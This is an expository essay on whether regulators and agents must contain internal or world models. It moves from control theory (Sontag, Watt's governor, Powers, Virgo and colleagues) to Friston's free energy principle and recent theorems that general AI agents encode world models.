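Francis and Wonham's theorem suits engineers, who build the controller separately from the plant and can ask what happens when the plant changes. A living cell has no obvious boundary between controller and plant. In 2003, Sontag proved a version of the theorem that requires neither this boundary nor robustness to changes in the plant, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*.

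Some condition has to replace them, because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly and contains no model. Sontag's condition is *signal detection*, which means that a sudden change in the input must show up in the output. If a system meets this condition and its output still returns to zero for every signal in some class, then part of the system must be able to generate all those signals. That part's only input is the system's output. The theorem also places technical conditions on nonlinear systems, and it covers only signals that keep returning close to their earlier values, which include constants and sine waves but not ramps.

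The simple integrator shows how a model can turn up in a system that nobody divided into parts. Suppose an observer knows only that the output follows

*y*(*t*+1) = 0.5*y*(*t*) + *d*(*t*+1) − *d*(*t*).

The output responds to changes in *d*, but a constant *d* has no lasting effect. To behave like this, the system must carry the quantity 0.5*y*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) from one step to the next. If we call that quantity *u*(*t*+1), algebra gives *u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) − 0.5*y*(*t*), which is an integrator. The system therefore contains the model whatever it is made of, though the model may be a combination of several physical quantities rather than a removable component.

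Sontag's example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims towards food by sensing chemicals, a process called *chemotaxis*. Receptors on its surface control an internal signal to the motors that drive it. When the concentration of an attractant rises, the signal changes, then returns to its old value if the concentration stays at the new level. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that a leading model of chemotaxis contains an integrator. They argued that any robust mechanism for this perfect adaptation needs integral control in some form.

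The cell's memory is the number of methyl groups attached to its receptors. In a simplified version with invented numbers, one enzyme attaches 10 groups a second, and a second enzyme removes them only from active receptors, at a rate equal to the receptors' total activity. The number of groups stays constant only when the activity is 10. If a new dose of attractant cuts the activity to 6, the cell gains 4 groups a second at first. The extra groups make the receptors more active, and the gain continues until the activity returns to 10, whatever the dose.

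An engineer usually wants a disturbance to have no visible effect, but the temporary error is useful to the bacterium. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the mechanism as measuring change over time and smoothing out rapid noise. The lag of *c*/*k* may also be an advantage. When concentration rises steadily, the simple integrator leaves a steady error, so a bacterium swimming towards food would keep receiving a signal that conditions were improving. A second integrator would eliminate that signal.

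Real cells probably don't adapt perfectly. In the simplified example, perfect adaptation would require the second enzyme to work equally fast on receptors with and without attractant attached. If the two rates differ slightly, the bacterium has an imperfect integrator, much like the leaky one. *An approximate internal model principle* (Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias, 2008) proves that a system which detects its inputs and adapts approximately must contain an approximate model of them, with an error of the same order. This theorem is more relevant to biology, since *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may serve them well enough. The model the theorem requires is still tiny, because it represents a constant concentration and nothing about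 where the food is.

### A Bayesian interpretation

Many cognitive scientists use "internal model" to mean a set of beliefs that a brain revises by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked how such beliefs relate to the models in control theory.

One form of the internal model principle concerns an environment, a plant and a controller that change state in discrete steps. The whole system must reach its target and stay there, and from then on the controller must run without responding to the plant. Under these assumptions, the controller's states are an image of the whole system's states, in the sense of Ashby's condition *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). This goes further than Conant and Ashby's theorem because the controller's next state must also match the system's next state.

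The usual conclusion, that the controller models the environment alone, requires a further assumption. Once the system is on target, each state of the environment must occur with exactly one state of the whole system. The integrator satisfies this assumption because a disturbance of 8 always ends with a correction of −8. A controller that also contained a free-running clock would violate it, because the same disturbance could occur with any clock reading. Baltieri and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify in general.

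Each state of the controller can be read as a belief, meaning a list of the states the environment could be in. Suppose the environment steps through positions 0 to 5 in a cycle and pushes left at even positions and right at odd ones. A controller that alternates between two states, A and B, can cancel every push. State A then corresponds to the belief "0, 2 or 4" and state B to "1, 3 or 5". These beliefs list possibilities without assigning them probabilities. When the controller moves from A to B, its belief changes as Bayesian reasoning requires.

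The reasoning is very limited, because observations never change the beliefs. Someone who saw the environment at position 2 could predict position 3 next, but the interpretation gives the controller a blurred version of the environment, in which any even position may lead to any odd one, so seeing position 2 doesn't help. The possible beliefs also never overlap. A Kalman filter changes its estimate with each reading, and its estimates at different times can overlap. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard Bayesian interpretation as the more general idea, with the control engineers' model as a special case.

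Their proof also assumes that every system is fully observable, so the controller receives the plant's complete state as its input. A real thermostat has only a thermometer reading, which may be late or inaccurate. Noise is also a problem, because a controller that must keep a temperature within a band despite random draughts can never stop responding to the plant. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that many control strategies break their assumption for this reason.

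Wonham described the environment as a "convenient fiction" that specifies which signals a controller must handle. This description suits the alternating controller's environment, because the controller would work just as well if there were two positions or a hundred. The belief "0, 2 or 4" therefore comes partly from the observer, who chose to describe a cycle of six positions.

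## Regulation with no visible model

The internal model principle requires a model only where regulation has to be exact and robust. Many machines regulate well enough without meeting that standard, and some of them seem to contain no model. Because of these machines, some philosophers and roboticists have come to think that much intelligent behaviour does not need models either.

### Watt's governor

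James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

In a 1995 paper, the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor that would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and repeat. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. Van Gelder argued that it also has no representations, and that it is a better guide to how minds work than the digital computer. He later defended the general view that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998).

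Van Gelder gave four arguments that the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed. Bechtel answered all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they still rely on them. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but says that a representation also needs a user, which here is the valve.

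Van Gelder then denied that the angle even properly correlates with the speed, because it lags behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong. The argument van Gelder considered deepest was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing cannot stand in for another that it also affects.

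We can test Bechtel's view by changing how the angle depends on the speed and working out what happens to the engine. When the spindle turns steadily at ω radians per second, arms of length *l* settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the right-hand side is more than 1, the arms hang straight down.

| Spindle speed (revolutions per minute) | Angle of 50 cm arms | Angle of 40 cm arms |
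|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0° | 0° |
| 50 | 44° | 27° |
| 55 | 54° | 42° |
| 60 | 60° | 52° |
| 67 | 67° | 60° |

Suppose the spindle of an engine with 50 cm arms runs at the desired 60 revolutions per minute. Fitting 40 cm arms without adjusting the linkage reduces the angle at that speed to 52°, so the valve opens too far and the engine runs too fast. Changing the match between angle and speed has spoiled the regulation, so the angle passes the test that Williams applied to models. Too much lag in the arms also spoils regulation, because the valve closes late and the engine can swing between too fast and too slow.

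Bechtel is therefore right that the angle of the arms represents speed, but it does so only in the modest way that the metal strip in a thermostat represents temperature. If someone disconnects the spindle, the arms fall. Their angle doesn't indicate what the speed will be in ten seconds, and below about 42 revolutions per minute, the angle of 50 cm arms carries no information about speed. Bechtel calls this a low-level representation and allows that planning may require higher-level ones, because it often concerns absent things. The governor has nothing like Craik's small-scale model, so it remains a good counterexample to the idea that every regulator needs one.

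Watt's governor is not a counterexample to the internal model principle, because it does not hold the same speed when the load changes. A heavier load requires more steam, so the valve must be wider open and the arms lower. If the new load requires an arm angle of 54° instead of 60°, the spindle has to run at 55 revolutions per minute instead of 60. Removing this lasting error would take something like an integrator, which the governor lacks.

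### Vehicles and robots

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts. One of them has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor slows the motor on its own side. A lamp to the left slows the left wheel more than the right, so the cart turns left until it faces the lamp, then slows as it approaches and stops nearby. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side instead, the cart turns away from the lamp. Someone who saw only the behaviour might suppose that the cart had located the lamp and decided whether to approach it.

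The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real machines on similar lines at MIT. One of the first, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and several layers of control. The lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but there was no central map. In 1991 Brooks summed up the approach in the slogan that the world is its own best model. The world is always up to date and includes every detail, so a robot can look at it again instead of consulting a stored description.

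Regulating without a stored model saves memory but requires more sensing. If a target moves one place at a time round a ring of eight, a controller that forgets the target's last position must sense 3 bits per step instead of 1. When sensing is fast and easy, the memory saved may justify the extra 2 bits, especially in a changing environment, where a stored model can go out of date.

Relying on current sensor readings stops working when the sensors cannot detect the relevant part of the world. If a screen blocks the lamp, Braitenberg's cart has nothing to steer by, and a robot cannot sense a room it has left. Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, stored a map of landmarks so that it could find its way back to them. Delay causes a similar problem, because the controller's readings are then out of date.

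### Cancelling a disturbance nobody can see

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, thought psychologists had misunderstood what control systems do. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes experiments in which a practised person held a stick and watched a bar of light that moved up and down a screen. The bar's position depended on both the stick and a smoothed random signal from a computer. The person could not see the signal.

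To keep the bar still, the hand has to cancel the signal. Powers measured how well it did so by the *loop gain*, the factor by which a change is multiplied on one trip round the loop from eye to hand to screen. The gain was negative, because the hand opposes the change, and its size was typically at least 30. If the signal alone would move the bar 31 mm, a person with a gain of −30 moves it back 30 mm, leaving an error of 1 mm. The hand's movements therefore almost exactly mirror a signal that the person never sees.

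Powers's explanation does not require the person to model the signal. The hand only has to keep moving in the direction that reduces the visible error. It also has to move gradually, because correcting by 30 times the error at every step would make each error 30 times larger than the last, in the opposite direction. Powers calculated that the hand can move only a fraction of the way towards its calculated position at each step. For a gain of −30, that fraction must be less than 2/31, or about 6%.

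Powers also warned of a "behavioral illusion". If an experimenter halves the effect of the stick on the bar, the hand has to move twice as far to cancel the same disturbance. A graph of hand movements against disturbances would show a neat law, determined by the stick rather than the person. His own example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it turns its head to follow a bug. The head turns almost exactly as far as the bug moves, because any bird that keeps the bug's image in the middle of its retina must turn by that angle. An observer might mistake this geometric precision for a precisely calibrated response in the bird's nervous system.

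The same reasoning applies to an animal that presses a lever for food. Suppose it keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute if each pellet takes 10 presses, and 40 times if each takes 20. If the experimenter adds half a pellet a minute for free, the animal will press only 30 times a minute at 20 presses per pellet. Its goal and its way of pursuing it stay the same throughout, though the changes in behaviour can look like changes in the animal. Powers wrote in the teaching program *DEMO1* (1990) that living things control their perceptions by varying their actions, and do not control the actions themselves.

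The tracking results are good evidence that people can cancel a slow disturbance without a model of it, but weaker evidence about fast ones. Powers deliberately studied changes slow enough for delays to matter little, and his random signal contained little above 0.2 Hz. At that frequency, someone who copied the required movement 0.2 seconds late would leave an error of 25%. Someone who also assumed that the disturbance would keep its current velocity would reduce the error to about 3%. People who do as well as Powers's figure suggests may therefore be making simple predictions, unless most of the disturbance was much slower than 0.2 Hz.

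### Three claims about models

Powers's volunteers are very nearly models of the random signal by Conant and Ashby's definition, because the position of the hand is nearly a function of the signal. Yet the volunteers cannot predict what the signal will do next. The word "model" covers at least three different claims about a regulator.

A regulator *is* a model if its behaviour is an image of the regulated system's behaviour. It *has* a model if some of its internal states stand for states of the environment and it uses them to choose its responses. Virgo and colleagues take these two terms from Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. The weakest claim is that an observer *can describe* the regulator as having a model, by treating its internal states as beliefs that change reasonably.

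One of these claims can be true when another is false. A meteorologist has a model of storms without behaving like a storm, and the always-on heater in the vented greenhouse is a model by Conant and Ashby's definition without having one. The claims also need different evidence. Records of behaviour can show that a regulator is a model, but showing that it has one usually requires interfering with its insides, as in the example of the governor's arms. Mathematics alone can be enough to show that a regulator can be described as having a model.

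### Reading beliefs off a heater

Virgo and colleagues proved such a result. They treat the regulator, which they call the agent, and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step, one of the agent's rules determines its action from its internal state. The environment's rule takes that action and the environment's current state and gives the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The agent's second rule then determines its next state from its current state and the sensor reading.

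Suppose a heater warms a room by 1°C per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1°C per step when the heater is off. The sensor reads "low" at 19°C or below and "high" at 20°C or above. The heater is on after a low reading and off after a high one.

| Heater now | Temperature now | Next temperature | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 18 | 19 | Low | On |
| On | 19 | 20 | High | Off |
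| On | 20 | 21 | High | Off |
| On | 21 | 22 | High | Off |
| Off | 18 | 17 | Low | On |
| Off | 19 | 18 | Low | On |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Low | On |
| Off | 21 | 20 | High | Off |

The observer first chooses a *good set*, *G*, of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. Here *G* contains all eight combinations in the table, so the temperature should stay between 18 and 21°C. The room leaves that range if the heater is on at 21°C, which makes the next temperature 22°C, or off at 18°C, which makes it 17°C.

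The observer then looks for a *regulating set*, *R*. This is a non-empty part of the good set that is *forward-closed*, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. After the two combinations that lead out of the range are removed, each of the remaining six leads to another of the six. These six therefore form a regulating set, and the heater counts as a good regulator.

The beliefs come straight from this set. For an agent state *x*, the belief ψ(*x*) consists of every environment state *y* that occurs together with *x* in *R*:

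ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in *R*}.

When the heater is on, its belief is that the temperature is 18, 19 or 20°C. When it is off, its belief is that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21°C.

These beliefs also change correctly. Suppose the heater is on, with a belief of 18, 19 or 20°C. After a step of heating, the possible temperatures are 19, 20 and 21°C. A high reading rules out 19 and the heater switches off. The belief for the off state includes both 20 and 21. A low reading leaves only 19, but the heater stays on and its belief is again 18, 19 or 20, so some of the information from the reading is lost. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss as long as the new belief includes every temperature that the old belief and the reading leave possible.

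The general proof uses the same reasoning. Any environment state that the agent's belief includes forms a combination in *R* with the agent's state. Because *R* is forward-closed, the next combination is also in *R*, so the agent's next belief must include the environment's next state. Conversely, beliefs that always update in this way define a forward-closed set.

The observer can read the agent's goals from *G* in the same way as its beliefs from *R*. Since *R* lies inside *G*, the agent's goal is met in every situation the agent considers possible. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal will always be met.

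### Why the theorem covers every good regulator

Unlike Conant and Ashby's proof, this one does not require the regulator to be optimal, free of needless randomness or able to see the system's state. If a sensor reveals little, the belief includes more possibilities. The good set can also concern the agent's own state, such as an animal's body temperature, instead of the environment. The beliefs are still about the environment, so an animal that regulates only itself has a model of its surroundings in this sense.

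The theorem is so general partly because the definition of a good regulator is undemanding. A regulating set may contain a single combination. For example, a broomstick standing exactly upright on a cart whose motor never runs will stay upright if nothing disturbs it. The idle motor is therefore a good regulator by this definition, though the slightest draught would knock the broomstick over. An engineer would require the regulating set to include all the disturbances the cart is likely to meet. The proof also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random systems is not obvious.

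### What the observer chooses

The heater's beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer picks. Once the system settles, it alternates between only two combinations, on at 19°C and off at 20°C. These two also form a regulating set, and they give the heater different beliefs.

| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| Largest (six combinations) | 18, 19 or 20°C | 19, 20 or 21°C |
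| Smallest (two combinations) | 19°C | 20°C |

The same heater in the same room can be described as uncertain of the temperature or as certain of it, and nothing inside the heater determines which description is right.

The observer also chooses the goal. A heater that is stuck on is a bad regulator of comfort, but an excellent one if the goal is to make the room as hot as possible. The observer partly chooses the environment too. If the heater would also work in a fish tank, then by the theorem it has a model of the fish tank, even though it may never have been in one.

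Virgo and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They add that the choices are not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. For example, if someone swaps the sensor wires so that the heater comes on after a high reading and goes off after a low one, the room leaves the 18–21°C range within three steps from every starting combination. No regulating set then exists for that goal, and no observer can describe the heater as successfully pursuing it with a correct model of the room.

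### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop holds a door open without sensing or doing anything. In this theory it is an agent with one internal state, one action and one possible reading. Because it has only one state, it has only one belief, which never changes: that the door is in one of the positions in the regulating set. This belief is a *trivial model*. It may describe the door in great detail, but it does not vary with the doorstop's internal state, so it explains nothing about how the doorstop works.

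Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who looks for clues and interviews witnesses until only one suspect remains. Suppose there are eight suspects and each of three clues rules out half of those remaining. The detective's state changes after each clue, as the belief narrows from eight suspects to four, then two, then one, and the next question depends on who is left. An observer who did not know the detective's beliefs would find the investigation hard to explain.

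Baltieri and colleagues identify a similar problem with the claim that one system *is* a model of another. Suppose we treat a clock and a kettle that don't affect each other as a single system. The clock is a simplified image of that system, because it still runs by its own rule when we ignore the kettle. It therefore meets their definition of a model, but nobody can learn anything about the kettle from it.

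Most regulators fall between the doorstop and the detective. The toy heater has two beliefs. It switches between them as its sensor reading changes, and each goes with a different action. Braitenberg's cart would have more beliefs, such as "the lamp is to the left", if we treat its latest sensor readings as its internal state. But all these beliefs are about the present, and the cart cannot use them to test a route before taking it. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, but they suggest that triviality depends on how closely the agent's internal states and its environment are intertwined.

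They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers begin by building a model. An engineer can make a good doorstop without considering what beliefs to attribute to it, even though the theorem guarantees that it can be described as having a model.

### Can compression reveal a model?

An observer's description doesn't settle whether a regulator really contains information about its world. Ruffini's *Algorithmic Regulator* seems to offer a way to find out from the record of outcomes. Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the record's shortest description, and a large Δ is supposed to be evidence that the regulator and the world share a lot of information.

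The theory assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps, with no outside noise. A regulator that is off sends only zeros. The theory does not assume linearity, perfect regulation or a particular kind of regulator.

Ruffini's bound, which treats shorter programs as more probable, implies that any one pair of world and regulator is unlikely if the two share much less information than Δ. Ruffini then claims that the total probability of all pairs whose shared information falls at least *k* bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2^−*k*. This does not follow, because there may be enormously many such pairs, and their small probabilities can add up to a large one.

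Suppose a machine prints a fixed sequence of a million random-looking bits unless someone holds down a button, in which case it prints only zeros. A brick on the button is the regulator. The output takes about a million bits to describe without the brick and perhaps a few dozen with it, so Δ is close to a million. Yet the brick shares almost no information with the machine. Each machine of this kind is extremely improbable, because its program must contain a specific million-bit sequence. But there are 2^1,000,000 such sequences, and the same brick works on every one of the machines, so their huge number nearly cancels out the small probability of each.

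Ruffini gives a similar example in an appendix and concedes that a simpler record in a particular case does not prove that the world and the regulator share information. The probabilistic argument was meant to solve this problem, but it only limits the probability of individual pairs. A large Δ is good evidence that the regulator makes a difference to the outcome, but not of how much is due to the regulator and how much to a world that happens to be easy to control.

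Δ is still a useful measure of regulation, within limits. No program can calculate the length of the shortest description in every case, so Ruffini suggests compressing both records with the same ordinary compressor, such as gzip, and comparing their sizes. Like Conant and Ashby's entropy, this measure favors predictable outcomes whether or not anyone wants them, so the brick scores equally well even if the machine was supposed to print its message.

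Ruffini also argues that a successful regulator behaves as if it had an objective and a planner. He explains that this is a way of representing its behaviour, and that every deterministic regulator has a policy, meaning a rule that maps past events to actions. The brick's policy is to press the button whatever happens.

### The free energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* applies related ideas to living things. An organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions, so it has to avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. The *surprise* of an observation *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is its probability according to the organism's model. Free energy, *F*, is

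*F* = −log *p*(*o*) + *D*,

where *D* measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of the observation are from those that Bayes' rule would give. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce it by correcting its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

Average surprise over a long period cannot be lower than the entropy of the observations, so keeping free energy low also keeps entropy low. Low entropy was Conant and Ashby's criterion for a good regulator. Friston and others have cited the good regulator theorem to support the idea that an organism must model its environment to survive. But the theorem yields only a mapping from states to responses, and Friston's theory requires a model that assigns probabilities to observations and their causes.

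An animal could also satisfy the entropy criterion by shutting itself in a dark, silent room, where its observations would be very predictable, just as an overheated greenhouse can have a very predictable temperature. Supporters of the principle reply that an animal expects to be fed and active, so it would find hunger in a dark room surprising. This answers the objection by building the animal's goals into its model, but the principle then cannot predict what the animal will do until someone finds out what it expects.

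Researchers also disagree about whether organisms calculate anything like free energy or can only be described as if they did. Some versions of the theory use a "synchronisation map", which relates an organism's internal states to the states of its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues note that this map resembles their own belief map, and that their work was partly an attempt to understand one of Friston's arguments without its approximations and technical assumptions. They do not know whether the two results are precisely connected. If they are, the mathematics would support attributing beliefs to a doorstop as well as to a brain, and only experiments on the brain could show whether it uses those beliefs.

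## Whether capable AI agents must learn a world model

Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to every good regulator, even a doorstop, so their theorem cannot show which AI systems have learned how their environments work. In AI, a *world model* predicts how the environment's state will change after a given action. Engineers build some agents around such a predictor, but a *model-free* agent has no separate one. It learns directly which actions to take from the rewards it gets for good results in training. If this were enough for general competence, AI researchers could skip the hard work of modelling the world, much as Brooks hoped to do in robotics by using the world as its own best model.

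*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that sufficiently general agents must learn a world model. If an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals in an environment, an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

### Choices that reveal probabilities

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. A *transition probability*, P, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

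A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, each now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a choice between several such lists. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of items in its longest list, which here is three. The agent receives a goal and acts without any randomness. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible chance is 60% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

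Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who does not know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open more than *k* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button that matches the more likely result.

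| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The observer raises *k* from zero until the robot switches to green. A switch at 7 suggests the door opens about seven times in ten. The observer needs only the robot's first move for each *k*, so the robot never has to push the door. If δ is 0.1, the robot must switch at 7, since any other choice would reduce its chance of success too much. If δ is 0.5, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8.

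The values of *k* serve the same purpose as the plants of different prices in Wentworth's theorem. Each value forces the agent to distinguish chances above some threshold from chances below it. An agent with a single goal would reveal much less about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent that bases each action only on the current state has 5²⁰ possible policies, so its choices for one goal can carry at most about 46 bits of information about the environment, which has 2,000 transition probabilities.

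### The accuracy of the recovered model

Each push adds two items to the list (push the door, then see whether it opens), and the button adds one, so 50 pushes make a goal of depth 101. For goals of depth *n*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The observer's estimate of the probability would be between 0.425 and 0.575. The table gives the limit for other agents, with P still at 0.5.

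| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |

Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. The formula's error bound is looser than necessary for agents that always choose correctly. Such an agent switches at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average. With 50 pushes, its error is therefore at most 0.02, while the formula's bound is 0.07.

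Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as *n*^(−1/2), where *n* is the depth an agent could handle at a given average failure rate. The method worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

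| Training steps | Error with goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For any one agent, deeper questions soon stop improving the model that the observer recovers. The remaining error is probably in the agent's own model of the environment, which is still rough after 500 steps because the agent has tried each action in each state only about five times.

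All the agents in this experiment had explicit world models, which they learned from the random movements and used for planning. The recovery method did not use these models, so the experiment is a fair test of the method, but it provides no evidence about whether agents built without a model acquire one.

The method would also require far more questions in a larger environment. With 50 attempts, an observer who halves the range of *k* with each question needs about six questions for each transition probability, or 12,000 for this small environment. An environment with a million states and five actions has five trillion transition probabilities.

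### Agents with immediate goals

A robot that only has to get the door open at the next step needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, so it would push whether the chances were 70% and 20% or 31% and 30%. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such immediate goals even if an observer can't use its choices to narrow the range of any single transition probability.

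The proof relies on the possibility that all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so no pattern of choices can rule out any value of P. An observer therefore cannot count on recovering a model from such an agent, though the agent may still have one. The main theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat or Watt's governor either, because each has one fixed goal.

### Random choices and hidden states

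*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state.

With a random agent, the observer looks for the value of *k* at which green becomes the more probable choice. This requires δ to be less than 1/2, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds half the time whatever *k* is. That is always at least half the best possible chance, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. When δ is small enough, the error still falls as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of attempts, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's limit is 0.12 instead of 0.075. In practice, the observer would also have to repeat each question many times to estimate how often the agent chooses each button.

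The same limit applies if the agent sees only part of the environment, or nothing at all. This is surprising, because a blindfolded robot has to find the door before it can push it. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door the required number of times. Its route doesn't affect how often the door opens. It may even achieve the goal without being able to tell. The only difficult decision is which button to press, and for that the robot needs to know the probability that the door opens and do some arithmetic.

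Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the environment's true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, and all states looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

The explanation also applies to the original theorem, since a robot that sees everything could wander at random after pressing the button. The goals in the proof test whether an agent knows the odds, not whether it can find its way or plan a route.

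Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. An either-or goal with 50 pushes is a list of 2⁵⁰ acceptable sequences, because every order of openings and failures counts separately. For agents that do not choose at random, goals with only two sequences are enough. The observer asks whether the agent would rather aim for several openings in a row or several failures in a row. With the 70% door, an optimal robot prefers three openings (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four openings (24%). These two choices place P between 0.682 and 0.725.

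With such goals, and δ below 1/2, the error falls as log *N*/*N*, which is faster than 1/√*N*. For a perfect agent, though, the original goals already give an error of about 1/*N*. More importantly, the theorem now covers agents with a much narrower range of abilities.

### Containing a model and using one

Two robots could make the same choices in the 20-state environment in different ways. One stores the transition probabilities and calculates the odds whenever it receives a goal. The other stores a table with the correct first move for each either-or goal, and wanders after making that move. For goals with 50 attempts, the table has 2,000 × 51 = 102,000 entries. An observer would recover the same probabilities from both robots, but the second robot never predicts anything. Its table contains the information, but only the observer uses it to calculate predictions.

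Richens and colleagues accept this distinction. They prove that an agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with the model or is in any sense aware of it. So "contain", the verb in Cifuentes's title, describes the result better than "need". Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is correct if "model" means information that someone could extract, but the theorem does not show that the agent itself must run a model.

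The robot with the table can handle only the goals used in the proof, whereas a general agent must handle far more. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, and each set of combinations defines a goal of the form "eventually reach one of the combinations in this set". That gives about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, goals, and no machine could store a separate answer for each. A general agent must therefore compute its answers from something smaller, as the pump controller computed its settings from twenty numbers, and a set of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a working model inside a general agent, but it depends on a memory limit that is not part of the theorem, and it does not establish what form the smaller mechanism would take.

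Real agents may also not meet the theorem's conditions. A robot could be excellent at cleaning but very bad at judging whether a door is more likely to open 26 times in 50 than 25. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about the robot, though the experiment suggests that the method may work for agents that are good on average. Richens and colleagues add that the method can underestimate how well an agent knows its environment if the agent plans badly.

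The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition is broader than Craik's idea of a model that the agent can run. By Zhu's definition, the robot with the table arguably has a world model, and so does almost any agent that has learned to act well.

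Even on the weaker reading, the theorem gives the observer a numerical prediction for every action in every state. This is a much stronger result than the 1970 theorem, which a heater that is always on can satisfy.

### New goals and new environments

The sticky door always opens with the same probability, so the 2025 theorem does not require the agent to notice if the hinge rusts and the probability drops from 70% to 40%. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already studied agents that can cope with such changes. They kept the goal the same, varied the environment, and proved that an agent which does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a *causal model*. Such a model specifies which things influence which, as well as how often they occur together.

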